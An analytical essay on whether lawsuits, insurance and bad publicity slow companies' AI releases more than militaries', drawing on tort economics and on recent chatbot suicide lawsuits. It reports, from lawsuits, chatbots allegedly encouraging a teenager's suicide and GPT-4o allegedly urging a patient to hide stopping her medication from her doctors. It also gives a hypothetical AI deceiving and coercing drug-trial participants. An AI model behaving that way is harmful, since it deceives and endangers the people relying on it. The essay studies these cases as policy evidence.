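# Why lawsuits, costs and bad publicity slow companies' AI releases, and whether they slow militaries

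## What is the argument that companies are held back and militaries are not?

Companies and militaries both use artificial intelligence (AI) where a mistake can injure or kill someone. A common argument in AI policy is that they face very different consequences when this happens. A company that releases a harmful system may be taken to court, lose customers and investors, and be refused insurance, so it has reasons to test the system for longer or hold it back. A military escapes much of this because courts often shield it, secrecy hides its errors, and many of the people it harms by mistake are foreigners who don't vote in its country or buy from it. On this view, militaries will adopt AI earlier or less carefully than companies would.

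Suppose a company's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, and a user takes it and falls ill. The user can sue, usually for negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. They would have to show, roughly, that a careful company would have caught this kind of answer or warned about it. If the claim succeeds, the company is liable, meaning it has a legal duty to pay for the harm it caused. It may also suffer a reputational loss, which is a fall in its value beyond any fines and damages, because customers, staff or investors trust it less. The user can show the chatbot's answer to a lawyer or a journalist. The company can withdraw the product within hours, and if it refuses, a court or a regulator may be able to force it to.

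Now suppose that an army's targeting software marks a house as an enemy post, an officer approves the strike, and a family was living there. Nearly all the harm is externalised, meaning that it falls on someone other than the party whose decision caused it, in this case the family. It would be internalised if it fell on the army. The survivors may never learn that software played a part, and the people who do know work under secrecy rules. Only the chain of command, or the government and legislature above it, can switch the system off.

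Real targeting errors are messier than this. On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US war with Iran, two American cruise missiles hit a school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the US was responsible. Almost seven months later, the US had not publicly accepted responsibility and the Pentagon had not released its report. Officials involved in the investigation blamed outdated intelligence, rushed planning, cuts to civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on AI. A month before that article, Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, had read the evidence then available as pointing to wider failures in US targeting rather than a discrete AI error.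 Minab is therefore better evidence about who learns of an error, and how late, than about what the software did. Even then, the secrecy was incomplete, because officials talked to reporters and United Nations investigators reached their own findings.

### Sullivan's version

In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, Scott Sullivan (2026) argues that the feedback that ordinarily restrains a new technology is weak in the military and in places has the opposite effect. Sullivan teaches law at the US Military Academy at West Point, but the article, published in March on the legal site Lawfare, gives only his own opinion.

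Sullivan's argument starts from incentives. A profitable company has little reason to replace processes that work, especially where failure is expensive. Medicine has some of the most mature AI tools of any industry, yet doctors have been slow to use them, partly because they may be liable for harm from an AI output that standard practice does not yet cover. Commanders have more reason to adopt AI quickly, because a small edge in speed or precision is worth a great deal in war. They also don't know how far the other side has got, so they prepare for the worst case, and uncertainty about AI becomes a reason to hurry. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which Sullivan quotes, describes AI as a race. Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) disputes that premise. It accepts that the US and China are arguably close competitors, but argues that spending on AI does not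 meet the standard test of an arms race. That judgement is now five years old, and Sullivan's reasoning may need only that commanders believe they are racing.

A company also has to pay for a failed AI tool out of limited funds, and Sullivan notes that firms which used AI in hiring, customer service and content creation paid again when the tools broke the law or served customers badly. When a weapons project fails, taxpayers pay and the institution that bought it keeps operating. As an example, he cites the separate contracts, worth up to $200 million each, that the Pentagon signed with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic in mid-2025, and argues that no business would tolerate such a pattern of losses. This is probably his weakest example, because cautious buyers also use several suppliers to avoid depending on one, and large companies write off failed projects with their shareholders' money.

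Civilians bear the greater harm, and Sullivan's argument here does not depend on any error. The law of war forbids a strike whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage, and commanders apply that test strike by strike. Suppose each lawful target justifies risking two civilian deaths. An army that finds ten targets a week may then lawfully risk twenty deaths a week. With software that finds a hundred, it may risk two hundred, and every strike still passes the test. Sullivan has in mind the targeting systems that Israel used in Gaza, but the reasoning is general. Liability for negligence would not cover this harm even if someone could sue, because it can occur without anyone being careless.

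Sullivan's remaining example of externalised cost is Test in Ukraine, through which the government-backed accelerator Brave1 lets foreign arms companies try their products at the front. The companies get combat data almost at once, while Ukrainian soldiers and civilians are harmed when the products fail. But in this example, companies are the ones who escape the harm. The Ukrainian state bears much of it and goes ahead anyway, presumably because it would lose more by waiting.

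Finally, Sullivan argues that secrecy keeps outsiders from knowing how well military AI systems perform. When a chatbot invents legal citations, a judge notices, and when a hiring tool discriminates, the rejected applicants sue. After an air strike, there may be nobody who knows what happened and is free to say so. Analysts tend to see what they expect, and military researchers whom Sullivan cites attributed about half of all civilian-harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. Institutions also reward reports of success. Classification keeps performance data from outsiders, and in American courts the state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence on national security grounds. But the misidentifications Sullivan cites predate current targeting software, and secrecy makes it as hard to show that the software does better than human analysts as to show that it does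 worse.

He names military programmes to support his claim that militaries are not held back. For his claim that companies are, he mostly cites types of company, and he names no firm that delayed an AI release for fear of a lawsuit.

### The thesis Sullivan answers

Sullivan was replying to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, who wrote the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform economies. They separate the invention of new methods from innovation (building products with them), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use one) and diffusion (the spread of use through society), and they argue that each has its own speed limit. The limits are tight where errors are grave. The hospital-software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening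 reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like that, and regulators who know about them, keep complex AI out of high-stakes decisions for a long time. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds malpractice liability and professional codes to the restraints on doctors.

They do not assume that companies are careful by nature. Steamboats, mines and meatpacking all went through races to the bottom on safety, which they say happened because companies could make others bear the cost of poor safety. The races ended when regulation, including liability, made the companies pay. Their encouraging example is self-driving cars, where Cruise, an aggressive company, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. They find social media discouraging because it is very hard to trace a particular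 harm to a feed's algorithm, and neither the market nor regulators did much to restrain the companies.

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their argument because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and "unique dynamics that require a deeper analysis". Sullivan acknowledges the exclusion, so his article fills a gap they left and does not really contradict them. They see little reason for countries to race each other into unsafe civilian AI, because the accidents would mostly happen at home. Weapons do much of their damage elsewhere, which may help explain why Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out.

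The thesis is mostly about slow use, and much less about slow release. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion in their guide. A developer can give hundreds of millions of people a new capability almost at once, but a hospital may then take years to rely on it. The hospital's slowness doesn't show that fear of lawsuits slows the laboratory that built the model. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they also grant that slow diffusion offers no protection against misuse, since an attacker can do harm without first reorganising an institution. An army falls somewhere between the hospital and the attacker, because it means to harm an enemy but is also a very large organisation with procedures to change.

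### Four claims in one argument

The argument joins four claims, and one can accept some of them without the rest:

- (a) Lawsuits, costs and bad publicity change what companies release.
- (b) The law spares militaries the same pressures.
- (c) Nothing of similar force takes their place.
- (d) Militaries therefore deploy AI earlier, or with less care.

Evidence for (a) would be a release that a company delayed, altered or withdrew after a lawsuit, an insurer's refusal or a scandal, and would otherwise have gone ahead with. It is hard to show that a release would otherwise have gone ahead, because companies also hold back products that do not work, and some setbacks come from regulators rather than courts, as when Cruise fell behind after losing its licence. There is also some reason to expect the pressure on companies to be weak. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) argued that organisations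 building AI are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harms their technologies cause. If he is right, companies also leave others to bear that cost, and exempting militaries from liability removes a constraint that had little effect on companies.

Statutes and judgments bear on (b) more directly. They show whether any court will hear the victims of a military error, whether any victims have won, and whether they can sue the supplier if they cannot sue the state. The supplier matters because private companies build much of the software. Palantir, for example, makes the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses in choosing targets. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reported that after Minab, Palantir maintained that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficient intelligence. The company also built new tools to flag inconsistencies that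 human reviewers might have missed.

That repair is a little evidence on (c), since Palantir appears to have made it without a judgment against the company. Much of the argument rests on this claim. Immunity from lawsuits does not make an army reckless if testing, legal review or fear for its own soldiers restrains it instead. Kane and Chaudhry recount that in 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries running in a largely automatic mode shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three of the coalition's own aircrew. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) stresses that defence systems must already comply with assurance frameworks, formal procedures for showing that a system's risk stays within a set threshold, but warns that AI is weakening those thresholds. Judging the claim requires evidence on whether such checks have ever stopped or delayed an AI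 system, and whether there are still staff to carry them out. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon cut the staff of its operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025.

Claim (d) could be false even if the other three are true, because militaries may be slow for reasons that have nothing to do with courts. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, lists eight kinds of barrier, from technical limits and cultural inertia to procurement and oversight. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, worried in ChinaTalk's April 2025 interview *AGI and the Future of Warfare* that the US government would lag in adopting what American companies invent. Steckler expects a total war against an equally powerful enemy to lower most of the barriers he lists, so evidence from peacetime may not apply to such a war. Claim (d) could also be true for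 reasons unrelated to law, since a country under attack might hurry even if the people it harmed could sue in any court.

Showing that militaries deploy AI earlier than companies also takes different evidence from showing that they deploy it with less care. Dates are often public, but the test records and error rates that would show how much care was taken mostly are not. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody inside or outside the Maven programme can say how many of its identifications in the Iran campaign were correct.

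### What "deployment" can mean

Claim (d) depends on what "deploy" means, and people use the word for at least three different acts. One is public release, in which a company offers a system to anyone who wants it, and armed forces rarely do this.

Internal use means an organisation gives a system to its own staff. Banks and hospitals do this, and the Pentagon does it on a vast scale through GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial AI models. Much of this use is mundane. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a majority of doctors in an American Medical Association survey reported using AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes, and only about 12% in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

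An AI system is used in weapons or targeting if it helps to choose or strike a target. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Dong and colleagues, 2025) focuses on a narrower class, lethal autonomous weapons that rely on AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. Most military AI today is not of this kind. Steckler describes mainly narrow tools that help people process data, and notes that even the drones in Ukraine need at least one human pilot.

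Many comparisons between the two sectors set a company's public release against a military's targeting system, so they compare different activities as well as different institutions. A fairer test would compare the Pentagon's office chatbot with a bank's, and targeting software with civilian uses in which an error can kill, such as medicine and driving. Even then, which sector moved first depends on whether military deployment is dated from the early image-recognition tools or from large language models. Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, has been in development since 2017. For most of that time it relied on computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, and it only recently added language models such as Anthropic's Claude.

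## How does the prospect of being sued change a decision to release?

According to a standard account in economics and law, people take more precautions when lawsuits make them pay for the accidents they cause. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand turned this idea into a test for negligence. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk, and Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone on board. He said this depended on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability that the barge would break away (P) and the loss if it did (L). The owner is negligent if B is less than P × L, because the precaution would then have cost less than the expected harm.

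The legal scholar Guido Calabresi asked in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) which rules would minimize the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. His answer was often to charge whoever could avoid the accident most cheaply. The economist Steven Shavell (2005) puts the theory in mathematical form in *Liability for Accidents*. If an injurer spends x on care, the chance of an accident is p(x), and the harm is h, then the best outcome for society is the x that minimizes x + p(x)h. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, so its own expected costs are also x + p(x)h and it chooses the x that is best for society. Under negligence, it pays only if its care fell below the standard set by a court. If the court sets the standard at the best x, the injurer will meet it, because that is cheaper than taking less care and paying for the harm.

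Courts apply negligence to most accidents and keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. Shavell points out that under negligence, an injurer who takes due care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, and so has no reason to do the dangerous activity less often. A company that tested every AI model to the accepted standard would have no reason under negligence law to release fewer models.

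### A rule for delay

Holding a system back for more testing is a precaution like any other. It costs the company profit, and it may lower the chance that the system does harm. Let p0 be the chance of harm if the company releases now and p1 the chance if it waits. Let D be the size of the harm, s the share of it that the company would have to pay, and A the company's assets. Waiting pays if

(p0 − p1) × min(sD, A) > profit lost by waiting

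The rule uses min(sD, A), the smaller of the two amounts, because a company can't pay out more than it has. It assumes strict liability and a company that cares only about its average result, so a 1% chance of losing $1bn counts the same as a certain loss of $10m.

Suppose that a delay would cost $40m in lost profit and cut the chance of a $10bn harm to other people from 2% to 1%. What the company does then depends on how much of the harm it would have to bear:

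| Who bears the harm | Most the decider can lose | Value of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company pays in full | $10bn | $100m | Wait |
| The company is liable in full but has assets of $2bn | $2bn | $20m | Release |
| The company pays nothing (s = 0) | $0 | $0 | Release |
| The decider pays nothing to others, but a further $5bn of harm falls on itself | $5bn | $50m | Wait |

In every row, the delay prevents at least $100m of expected harm, so it is worthwhile for society unless it costs the system's would-be users more than about $60m. The company's decision changes from row to row only because its share of the harm changes. With these numbers, the company waits if it has more than $4bn to lose and would have to pay for more than 40% of the harm.

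The last row matters most for armed forces. In the United States, the statute that lets people sue the federal government excludes claims arising from combat and allows neither strict liability nor punitive damages (Cohen and Burrows, 2007, *Federal Tort Claims Act*). For a military, s may therefore be close to zero. But an army whose AI fails can lose its own soldiers and aircraft, as in the Patriot accidents of 2003, or even the battle, and it bears those losses whether or not anyone can sue. This reason for waiting disappears if the likely victims are all foreign civilians, and the row above then applies. The cost of waiting also differs in war, because a delay that leaves troops without a system that would have protected them could easily cost the army more than $50m. The army would then release the system even with its own people at risk.

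Under a negligence rule, a company that takes due care pays nothing even if the harm occurs. If a court would treat releasing without the extra testing as careless, waiting removes the whole 2% chance of paying, whereas under strict liability it only halves that chance. A company with assets of $3bn would release under strict liability, where waiting saves it an expected $30m, but would wait under negligence, where waiting saves it $60m.

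That result depends on the court agreeing that a careful company would have waited. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his law review article, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil doubts that victims could often show this. He explains that they would have to identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and that under current US law, not deploying the system does not count as one. A delay to run a particular test that other developers run might count. If the delay doesn't count, the company owes nothing whether or not it waits, which puts it in the third row of the table however rich it is.

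### Companies that can't pay in full

The company with assets of $2bn is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the full damages it could owe. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* why this weakens liability. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes them liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes them liable for $30,000. An electricity company with assets of $100m might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on running it safely.

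This problem depends on the size of the harm as much as on the size of the company, so it isn't limited to start-ups. A company with $100bn would behave as if a $1tn catastrophe were a tenth as bad as it is. However, *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* notes that under certain conditions judgment-proof injurers are too careful. One reason is that if the company goes bankrupt, victims can't take the money it has already spent on precautions. In the worked example, this lowers the effective cost of waiting by only about $400,000, far too little to change the decision.

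Insurance could in principle solve the problem, but Shavell showed that judgment-proof companies have little reason to buy it. If the company with $2bn bought cover for the full $10bn, four fifths of its premium would pay for losses it would otherwise leave to its victims. So governments sometimes make insurance compulsory. If an insurer charged exactly the expected loss, cover would cost $200m for an immediate release and $100m for a delayed one. The company would then save $100m by waiting, the same amount as a company that could pay in full.

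Testing lowers a company's premium only if the insurer can tell whether the company did it. If the insurer can't tell, it has to charge the same premium either way, and an insured company gains nothing from being careful. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) makes this point about insurance requirements in general, and adds that they may shut out companies that have few assets but do worthwhile work.

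Texas gives some evidence that compulsory insurance can work. In 2001 the state began requiring oil and gas drillers to insure against damage beyond what their own assets could cover. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used state records to compare small and large companies after the change. Small drillers' environmental record improved substantially, and they produced less. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), large drillers' violations of water protection rules showed no meaningful change, as one would expect if they could already pay for the damage they caused. Part of the improvement came from the worst small companies leaving the market, and larger companies with better records took over most of the lost production.

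This is a very direct test of the theory, but it may not carry over well to AI. Insurers in Texas set premiums partly on a driller's safety record, and nobody has a comparable record for rare, very large harms from AI.

### What liability did to older products

Most evidence on whether lawsuits make companies more careful before they release something new comes from research on product liability, a maker's or seller's legal responsibility for harm from a defective product. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. At the sample's average level of liability costs, these costs were associated with 15% higher spending on research and development relative to firm size. The association was positive at low and moderate costs and negative at very high ones. A plausible explanation is that moderate costs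 lead companies to design safer products, while very high ones make whole lines of business not worth keeping. But the study compared firms at one time, and firms that do a lot of research may also sell the kinds of product that attract lawsuits.

The prospect of very high legal costs can lead companies to leave a market, as happened with medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Its patients turned to suing DuPont, which had supplied the plastic and could afford to pay. Lawsuits against DuPont over these implants rose from one in 1988 to 17 in 1989, 55 in 1990 and 135 in 1994. DuPont and other suppliers of plastics and silicone stopped selling to makers of other implants too. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical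 devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because patients had reason to distrust the products themselves. Patenting in the remaining implant categories fell by 36% relative to other devices.

Worried patients or a general fear of lawsuits among implant makers could have produced the same fall. To check, Galasso and Luo compared American companies with foreign ones, which sold under the same American liability law but could more easily buy materials abroad. American implant patenting also fell relative to theirs, so the loss of suppliers probably explains much of the fall. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers of materials from liability unless they helped to design or make the implant, and patenting recovered gradually after four or five years. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1bn a year or more. They did not estimate how many injuries those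 devices would have caused, so the figure doesn't show whether patients were worse off overall.

The delay rule explains DuPont's decision quite well. Sales to implant makers were a tiny part of its business, so it gave up little profit by withdrawing, and it had enough assets to be worth suing. Because Vitek could not pay, the liability had moved to a company with more to lose. Galasso and Luo suggest that the same thing could happen in AI, where start-ups build products on inputs from much larger suppliers. A laboratory that sells a general-purpose model to a small maker of medical software could end up in DuPont's position.

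The implant study concerns a supplier's fear of being sued. The best evidence on lawsuits against manufacturers themselves is *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), which followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was fighting mass lawsuits over one type of device, it was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of that type in a given year. Other companies that sold the same type of device also slowed down, by about half as much. The effect did not spread to other types of device, and applications recovered around the second year after the lawsuits ended. The 40% figure is uncertain, because the estimate was roughly half as large after allowing for trends within very narrow technology areas.

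Devices released during and after the lawsuits also appeared to be safer. They had fewer reports of death and injury, and such reports made up a smaller share of all reported problems. But Galasso and Luo had no data on how often doctors used each device, so the lower number of reports could partly reflect fewer patients. The companies also filed more safety-related patents during the lawsuits.

On this evidence, liability led to fewer products and safer ones, but that doesn't show that the slowdown made them safer. Lawyers advise companies to be wary of redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because victims can use the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. A lawsuit may therefore delay a safer replacement too. The slowdown also began after people had been hurt, whereas the delay rule is about what a company does beforehand. Galasso and Luo summarise their earlier study,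 from 2017, on that question. In American states that made it harder to sue doctors, medical device patents fell, apparently because doctors had less reason to want devices that reduced their risks. None of this research covers a company holding back a finished product to test it for longer, which is the decision that matters most for AI.

Vaccines are a common example of liability driving products off the market. In the early 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine led some American manufacturers to stop making it. Congress responded in 1986 by limiting suits against the manufacturers and setting up a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, to compensate injured children without proof of fault. It had gone further in 1976 with the swine flu vaccine. Cohen and Burrows note that it made the federal government liable for injuries from that vaccine to the extent that manufacturers would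 have been.

The 1986 act's effect on new vaccines is harder to determine. Galasso and Luo cite the economist Amy Finkelstein (2004), who found that clinical trials of new vaccines rose 2.5-fold in response to three policies meant to increase the use of existing ones. Because that figure combines the effects of all three policies, it shows that vaccine makers respond strongly to expected profit but reveals little about how much lawsuits had been holding them back. A count of trials also doesn't show whether vaccines became more or less safe once manufacturers had less reason to fear lawsuits.

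### Hidden harm and slow courts

Victims can hold a company liable only if they can find out that it hurt them. For example, between 1999 and 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let manufacturers of about 100 types of medical device report many injuries and malfunctions to an unpublished database, which collected 5.8 million reports. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits became more likely as public reports increased, but that additional reports in the unpublished database made no difference.

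In the delay rule, hidden harm lowers s. If the victims who could trace their injury to the company had suffered only 30% of the harm in the worked example, waiting would be worth $30m and even a very rich company would release. Some harm from AI probably can't be traced to the company at all. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of a company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work, which let others run and modify it). Foreign laboratories learn from the weights and catch up, a rival at home hurries in response, and the rival's system then hurts someone. No court would hold the first company responsible for that injury.

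Courts are also slow. The mass lawsuits over medical devices took about seven years on average, and a payment that far off counts for less than profit lost today. If the company in the example discounts future costs by 10% a year, the $100m it would save by waiting is worth about $51m now, still enough to justify the delay. At 15% a year it is worth about $38m, which is not enough, so the company releases without waiting. The executives who choose the release date may also have left by the time anyone has to pay.

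### Making companies pay for near misses

Weil is mainly concerned with harm so large that no company could pay for it, or that no court would be left to order payment. He proposes making companies pay earlier, when a system causes a small harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, can't recruit enough people honestly, and deceives or coerces 100 of them into taking part. Each suffers harm worth $100,000, so ordinary compensation comes to $10m. If the court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1tn, the expected cost of that risk is $2bn. Divided among the victims, that would give each of them $20m in punitive damages on top of compensation.

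He combines this with strict liability and with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer would then have to persuade an insurer before deploying the model, which helps if the developer's own managers underestimate the risk. Harvard Law School's notice for a February talk by Weil, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), lists the same three measures.

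Current law makes it hard to award the punitive damages Weil proposes. American courts award them only for malicious or reckless conduct and are reluctant to let them far exceed compensation, but in Weil's example they would have to be 200 times compensation. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, there is also no precedent for basing them on harm that did not happen. Weil thinks state courts have the power to change these rules but that legislatures are more likely to do so.

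A court would also have to put a number on the chance of the catastrophe. If the jury settled on 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would fall from $2bn to $200m, and honest experts could easily disagree by that much. Weil accepts that this is hard, but replies that any policy to reduce AI risk depends on some such estimate, and that a jury would at least have an actual failure to learn from. That seems right, but a regulator can often act on a rough judgement that a risk is too high, without converting it into a sum of money.

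The judgment-proof problem also remains on a smaller scale, because an award of $2.01bn would bankrupt the company with assets of $2bn. In its simple form, the example makes the company bear the full $2bn risk only if a near miss is certain to happen first. If the chance of a near miss were one in ten, the company would expect to pay about $200m, unless the court multiplied the award by ten, which even fewer companies could afford.

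Weil concedes that his scheme works badly if small warning incidents are rare. A commenter on his summary worried that companies might learn to prevent the small failures that cost them money without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil replied that courts should award these damages only to the extent that the cheapest way of preventing the small harm would also have reduced the larger risk. This would partly remove the incentive to prevent only small failures, but juries would have one more difficult thing to estimate.

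Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung give liability a smaller role, filling gaps until regulation is in place. By Weil's account, they worry that legal doctrine will develop too slowly, that reckless developers will go ahead regardless, and that strict liability will discourage useful innovation. They suggest the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a model. It limited what American nuclear operators could owe after an accident and required them to insure up to that limit. Weil objects that this leaves the public carrying the worst risks. He finds that more acceptable for nuclear plants than for advanced AI, because regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe. The worked example supports him on incentives, since a legal limit of $2bn would reduce the value of waiting from $100m to $20m even for a company that could pay the full $10bn. The insurance requirement would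 do more for victims, who could at least count on the first $2bn.

Weil also acknowledges that liability, like much regulation, would start to break down if governments nationalised AI as it became more powerful.

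## Have lawsuits and insurers changed what AI companies release?

In late 2024, families began suing chatbot makers over suicides, and the companies have since changed their products several times. The dates of the suits and of most of the changes are public, so readers can check which came first. It is much harder to tell whether the suits caused the changes, because the same deaths also drew attention from legislators, regulators and journalists.

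### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters and create their own. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, became deeply attached to one of its chatbots, and in February 2024 he died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (2026) reports that she alleged the company had no proper safeguards against such a relationship and did not respond adequately when her son wrote about harming himself. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which, like DuPont in the jaw-implant cases, was the defendant that could afford to pay. Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* reports that Google had agreed a $2.7bn licensing deal with Character.AI in 2024 and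 hired both founders.

Product liability applies only to products, so much of the case depended on whether a chatbot is one. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal district court in Orlando, allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to accept the company's argument that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In January 2026, before any jury heard the case, the defendants agreed to settle it and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas on undisclosed terms. The settlement meant that no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, which does not bind other judges.

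Character.AI announced new protections for minors within a day of Garcia's suit. More followed in December 2024, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*, and by then the company faced a second suit. The largest change came in October 2025, when the company said it would stop users under 18 from having back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots.

Regulators and lawmakers were also pressing Character.AI by then. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, demanded information from several chatbot makers, including Character.AI and OpenAI. California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots on 13 October, and on 28 October two US senators proposed banning such chatbots for minors. Character.AI announced its own ban for minors the next day, citing news reports and questions from regulators.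 A company being sued would be unlikely to name the lawsuit as a reason, so the statement is weak evidence of whether the lawsuit influenced the ban.

The Californian law can't fully explain the ban, because it does not stop minors from using companion chatbots, and the governor vetoed a stricter bill on the day he signed the law. Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets* (2026) reports that the lawsuits prompted California's politicians to pass their chatbot bills. If so, the effects of the lawsuits and the legislation on the ban can't be fully separated. The company also had fairly little to lose from the ban, since by its own account minors made up less than a tenth of its users.

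### Raine v. OpenAI

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life, and that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety testing of the model, GPT-4o, into about a week to launch ahead of Google. If they are right about the testing, the prospect of a lawsuit did little to slow that release. OpenAI denies responsibility. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, a round-up from November 2026, quotes its defence that Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm, and lists the case without a verdict or settlement. Conway's view that an app's design can be a product does not bind the Californian court hearing the case.

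OpenAI published plans for better safeguards on the day the Raines sued, and promised parental controls a week later. On the day that Garcia and Adam's father testified in the Senate, it announced that it would estimate users' ages and give those who seemed to be minors a restricted version. It released the parental controls at the end of September. Safeguards take longer than a day to design, so OpenAI had probably been working on some of these already, and the lawsuit may have affected their timing more than their content.

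| Date | Pressure on the companies | Change to the product |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI announces protections for minors |
| December 2024 | Character.AI faces a second suit | Character.AI announces further features for teenagers |
| August to September 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI; the FTC questions chatbot makers; parents testify in the Senate | OpenAI releases parental controls and announces age prediction |
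| October 2025 | California passes a chatbot law; senators propose a ban for minors | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google settle five suits; Kentucky sues Character.AI | OpenAI starts to introduce age prediction |
| June to August 2026 | Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens |

The withdrawal of GPT-4o doesn't fit this sequence well. OpenAI first removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, almost three weeks before the Raines sued, then restored it for paying customers within days because users complained. Many customers wanted a model that its critics thought too agreeable, whereas the argument that markets restrain companies usually assumes that customers want the safer product. OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February 2026.

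Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, had died the day before. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a roughly 25-day plan for stopping her seizure medicine and urged her to keep it from her doctors. Their lawyers rely on OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. Under those rules, users cannot override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, but the guidance on regulated medical advice has less authority. The family argues that OpenAI knew how to build the stronger safeguard for medical advice but left it out.

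OpenAI has not yet answered in court. There is an innocent explanation for the difference. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, so a flat ban on medical answers would make it much less useful, whereas few users need it to recite a novel. But we would also expect these rules from a company that responds to liability, because copyright law is old and carries severe damages, while nobody yet knows what a court will award for bad medical advice from a chatbot.

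By October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, and that month eight states also sued it, each in its own courts. In a reply quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. Such measures help a company defend itself in court as well as helping its users. But the states argue that the added safeguards do not prove that the chatbot is safe, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*.

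### What the claims have cost

The terms of the Character.AI settlements are secret, so the best public measure of what AI litigation can cost is a copyright case. Authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 for using pirated books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was lawful, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library out of pirated copies. American copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, without proof of any loss. The case covered about 480,000 books, so damages could in theory have reached about $72bn. Anthropic settled for $1.5bn, or about $3,000 a book.

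Anthropic's revenue was then running at a little over $5bn a year, so the settlement came to about three and a half months of sales. Investors put another $13bn into the company the same month. A year later it was preparing a stock market listing that could be the largest to date, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

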